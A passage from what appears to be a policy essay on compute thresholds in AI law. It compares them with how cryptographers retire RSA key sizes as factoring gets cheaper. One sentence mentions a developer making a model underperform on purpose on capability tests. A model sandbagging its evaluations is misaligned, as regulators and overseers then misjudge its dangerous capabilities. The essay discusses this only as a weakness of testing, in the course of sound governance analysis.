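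*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and a fourth author, makes a similar case. The AI Act follows the same reasoning. According to Recital 112 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), developers have to reserve compute for training in advance. Developers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished.

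This defense is convincing where a second stage exists. In Europe, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold faces some paperwork and an argument with the Commission. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious because nobody may be looking at it, but the Commission can still designate it once somebody notices. Under the California and New York laws, which offer no such correction, a model below 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model, whatever it can do.

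If nobody examines the models below a compute threshold used as a first filter, the threshold should be well below the level where danger is likely. The American threshold is instead high, at ten times the European one, even though the duties it triggers for smaller developers are light enough that those developers could bear a lower threshold.

Another problem, which follows from Ord's work on inference, is that a line on training compute doesn't account for how a model is used. By his rule of thumb, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both lines, could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ if it used 100 times as much inference compute. Someone who needs only a few answers could afford that. Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability, since training the student model uses only a small part of the compute behind its abilities.

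Part of the shift toward inference still counts toward SB 53's threshold, because the law includes the compute used to generate practice answers during reinforcement learning. As developers use more compute at this stage, models that would once have stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP may exceed it.

### Proposals to replace or repair the line

Hooker suggested adjusting the threshold automatically, for example by covering a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures of risk. A percentage would keep the number of covered models manageable, but every model would eventually fall below the threshold as newer ones overtook it, however dangerous its capabilities remained.

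The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a review of its line every two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold between reviews, so the line could be badly out of date by each one. A larger problem is that the regulator could only raise the line, which corrects only the error of covering too many models. Under the bill, the line should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exempt the rest, and the regulator should take algorithmic progress into account. But if algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a dangerous capability, the line has to be lowered to cover it.

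Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should instead regulate companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development. A company's spending is easier to define than the compute behind one model, especially when the company builds models from parts of earlier ones. It also reflects the leading developers' research, which may create risks before they release anything.

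The FRONTIER Act borrows from this idea. It would require risk plans and audits only from developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenues above $50 million in that time. Those that spent $10 billion and earned over $5 billion would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organization. But both groups include only companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53's revenue test works the same way. These size tests therefore exempt some developers above the compute threshold from the heavier duties, without adding any developers below it. A law based only on size would also miss small developers, and would rely even more openly on their being unable to afford anything dangerous.

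A trigger based on tested capability addresses the danger directly. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, another recent bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have regulators define "capability or other thresholds" for models that could threaten national security or public safety. Regulators could use AISI's simulated networks as such a test, for example by covering any model that completes "The Last Ones" without help. That rule would cover Kimi K3 regardless of its training compute.

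Heim and Koessler anticipated the drawbacks of capability tests. The tests come late in a model's development and cost money, and a poor result may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities. A developer could also make its model underperform on purpose. With thousands of models to choose from, compute is a reasonable way to narrow down which ones to test, if the threshold is low enough.

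None of these triggers keeps a capability from spreading once it becomes cheap. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, therefore recommended using the time before that happens, which she called an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Heim and Pilz's critical period is a similar idea. When a leading developer first reaches a dangerous capability, governments can start to strengthen defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or repairing widely used software. They need to know only that other developers will probably catch up, not exactly when.

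Anthropic's partners did this with Mythos Preview and found thousands of flaws in their five to seven months. Replacing old hospital equipment or building vaccine factories takes longer, so defenders would have to start that work before the capability exists, based on a forecast.

### How cryptographers plan for falling costs

Cryptographers also rely on some computations being too large to carry out, but they expect those computations to become feasible. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, the public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages, and the only protection is that finding them takes too much computation.

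In August 1977 Scientific American published a message encrypted with a 129-digit number and offered $100 for decrypting it. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. A team finished factoring the number in April 1994, after eight months in which about 600 volunteers ran the calculation on some 1,600 computers connected through the internet.

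Cheaper computation explains only part of this failure. The paper that introduced RSA gives a formula for the number of steps that the best known method needed to factor a number n:

steps = exp(√(ln n · ln ln n)).

For 129 digits, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps. At a million steps per second, the speed assumed in the paper, that would have taken about 23,000 years. The famous estimate of 40 quadrillion years was more than a trillion times higher. The 1994 calculation took roughly 5,000 years of work for a machine executing a million instructions per second, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions. Steps and instructions are not quite the same, but the formula was clearly a much better guide than the famous estimate. The estimate of C was wrong from the start, and nobody in 1977 expected volunteers to donate the computers. Two years after the volunteers succeeded, a newer algorithm factored a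 130-digit number in a fraction of the computer time.

Cryptographers now publish schedules for retiring keys. Arjen Lenstra, who had helped lead the 1994 effort, and Eric Verheul proposed an influential one in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, that better algorithms halve the work of factoring in the same time, and that an attacker's budget doubles every ten years. Together these make an attack 2.7 times easier each year:

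2^(1/1.5) × 2^(1/1.5) × 2^(1/10) ≈ 2.7.

Cotra later used these same three trends to forecast AI. Lenstra and Verheul concluded that 1,024-bit keys, which have 309 digits, would be adequate only until 2002. NIST, the American standards agency, withdrew its approval for new signatures with such keys at the end of 2013. In a 2024 draft, it proposed discouraging 2,048-bit keys after 2030 and ending the use of RSA after 2035, because quantum computers might break it.

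Public factoring challenges show how much of the margin remains. The record for an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since February 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored a 260-digit (862-bit) number, according to Gudipati (2026) in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Cook calculates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a key of that size takes about as much work as trying 2⁷⁴ possible keys. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

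Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, by the standard formula for the number field sieve, the best current algorithm. If the computation a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, a dollar bought about nine times as much in 2026 as in early 2020. Cheaper hardware alone could therefore explain the new record. The obstacle for six years was probably that few people wanted to do the programming, which AI agents made easier. Similarly, the cost of training GPT-2 fell sharply after people started competing to lower it.

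By the same formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, and breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much. Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break a 1,024-bit key. Attackers would need 24 years to get from the 896-bit number to a 2,048-bit key at Lenstra and Verheul's rate, or 72 years at 1.4-fold a year. A new algorithm or a quantum computer could make both figures far too high, which is why NIST plans to replace RSA much sooner.

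### What AI policy can borrow

The expiry date would be the easiest for AI laws to adopt. A compute threshold could lapse after two years unless the regulator confirms, raises or lowers it. California will issue annual recommendations, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) calls for them from 2028, but the threshold stays the same unless the legislature acts.

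Lawmakers could also copy cryptography's safety margin. NIST retired 1,024-bit keys more than a decade before the public factoring record came near them. For AI, lawmakers could set the line at a tenth or a hundredth of the compute at which a capability first raises concern. If the compute needed for that capability falls threefold a year, a tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years and a hundredfold margin 4.2. A lower line would also put duties on many developers whose models are harmless, a greater burden than longer keys place on users in cryptography.

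Public challenges would replace guesses about r with measurements. A government institute could regularly publish the least compute and money with which anyone has passed a fixed test, as nanochat's leaderboard does for GPT-2. For dangerous capabilities, the institute could still publish the price, but it would have to keep some methods secret because the contest would otherwise help attackers.

Experts broadly agree on a formula that converts any key length into the work needed to break the key by factoring, but there is no equivalent for AI capability. Nobody can calculate how much compute a model needs to help build a weapon, and two tests of the same model can place its capabilities months apart. Any expiry date for an AI threshold will therefore be much less precise than one for a key.

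Cryptographers can also make an attacker's job vastly harder by doubling the length of a key, whereas changing a compute threshold does not make a capability more expensive to reach. The owner of a key can replace it when it becomes weak, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A model released when only a few groups could afford to run it therefore remains available when many can.

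Cryptography has a similar problem, because somebody can record an encrypted message now and decrypt it later. Cryptographers therefore choose a key that will stay strong for as long as the message must stay secret. Regulators could similarly set a compute threshold low enough to still cover a dangerous capability when defenses are ready. If hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable equipment and efficiency improves threefold a year, the threshold should start at no more than a ninth of the compute at which the capability first appears.
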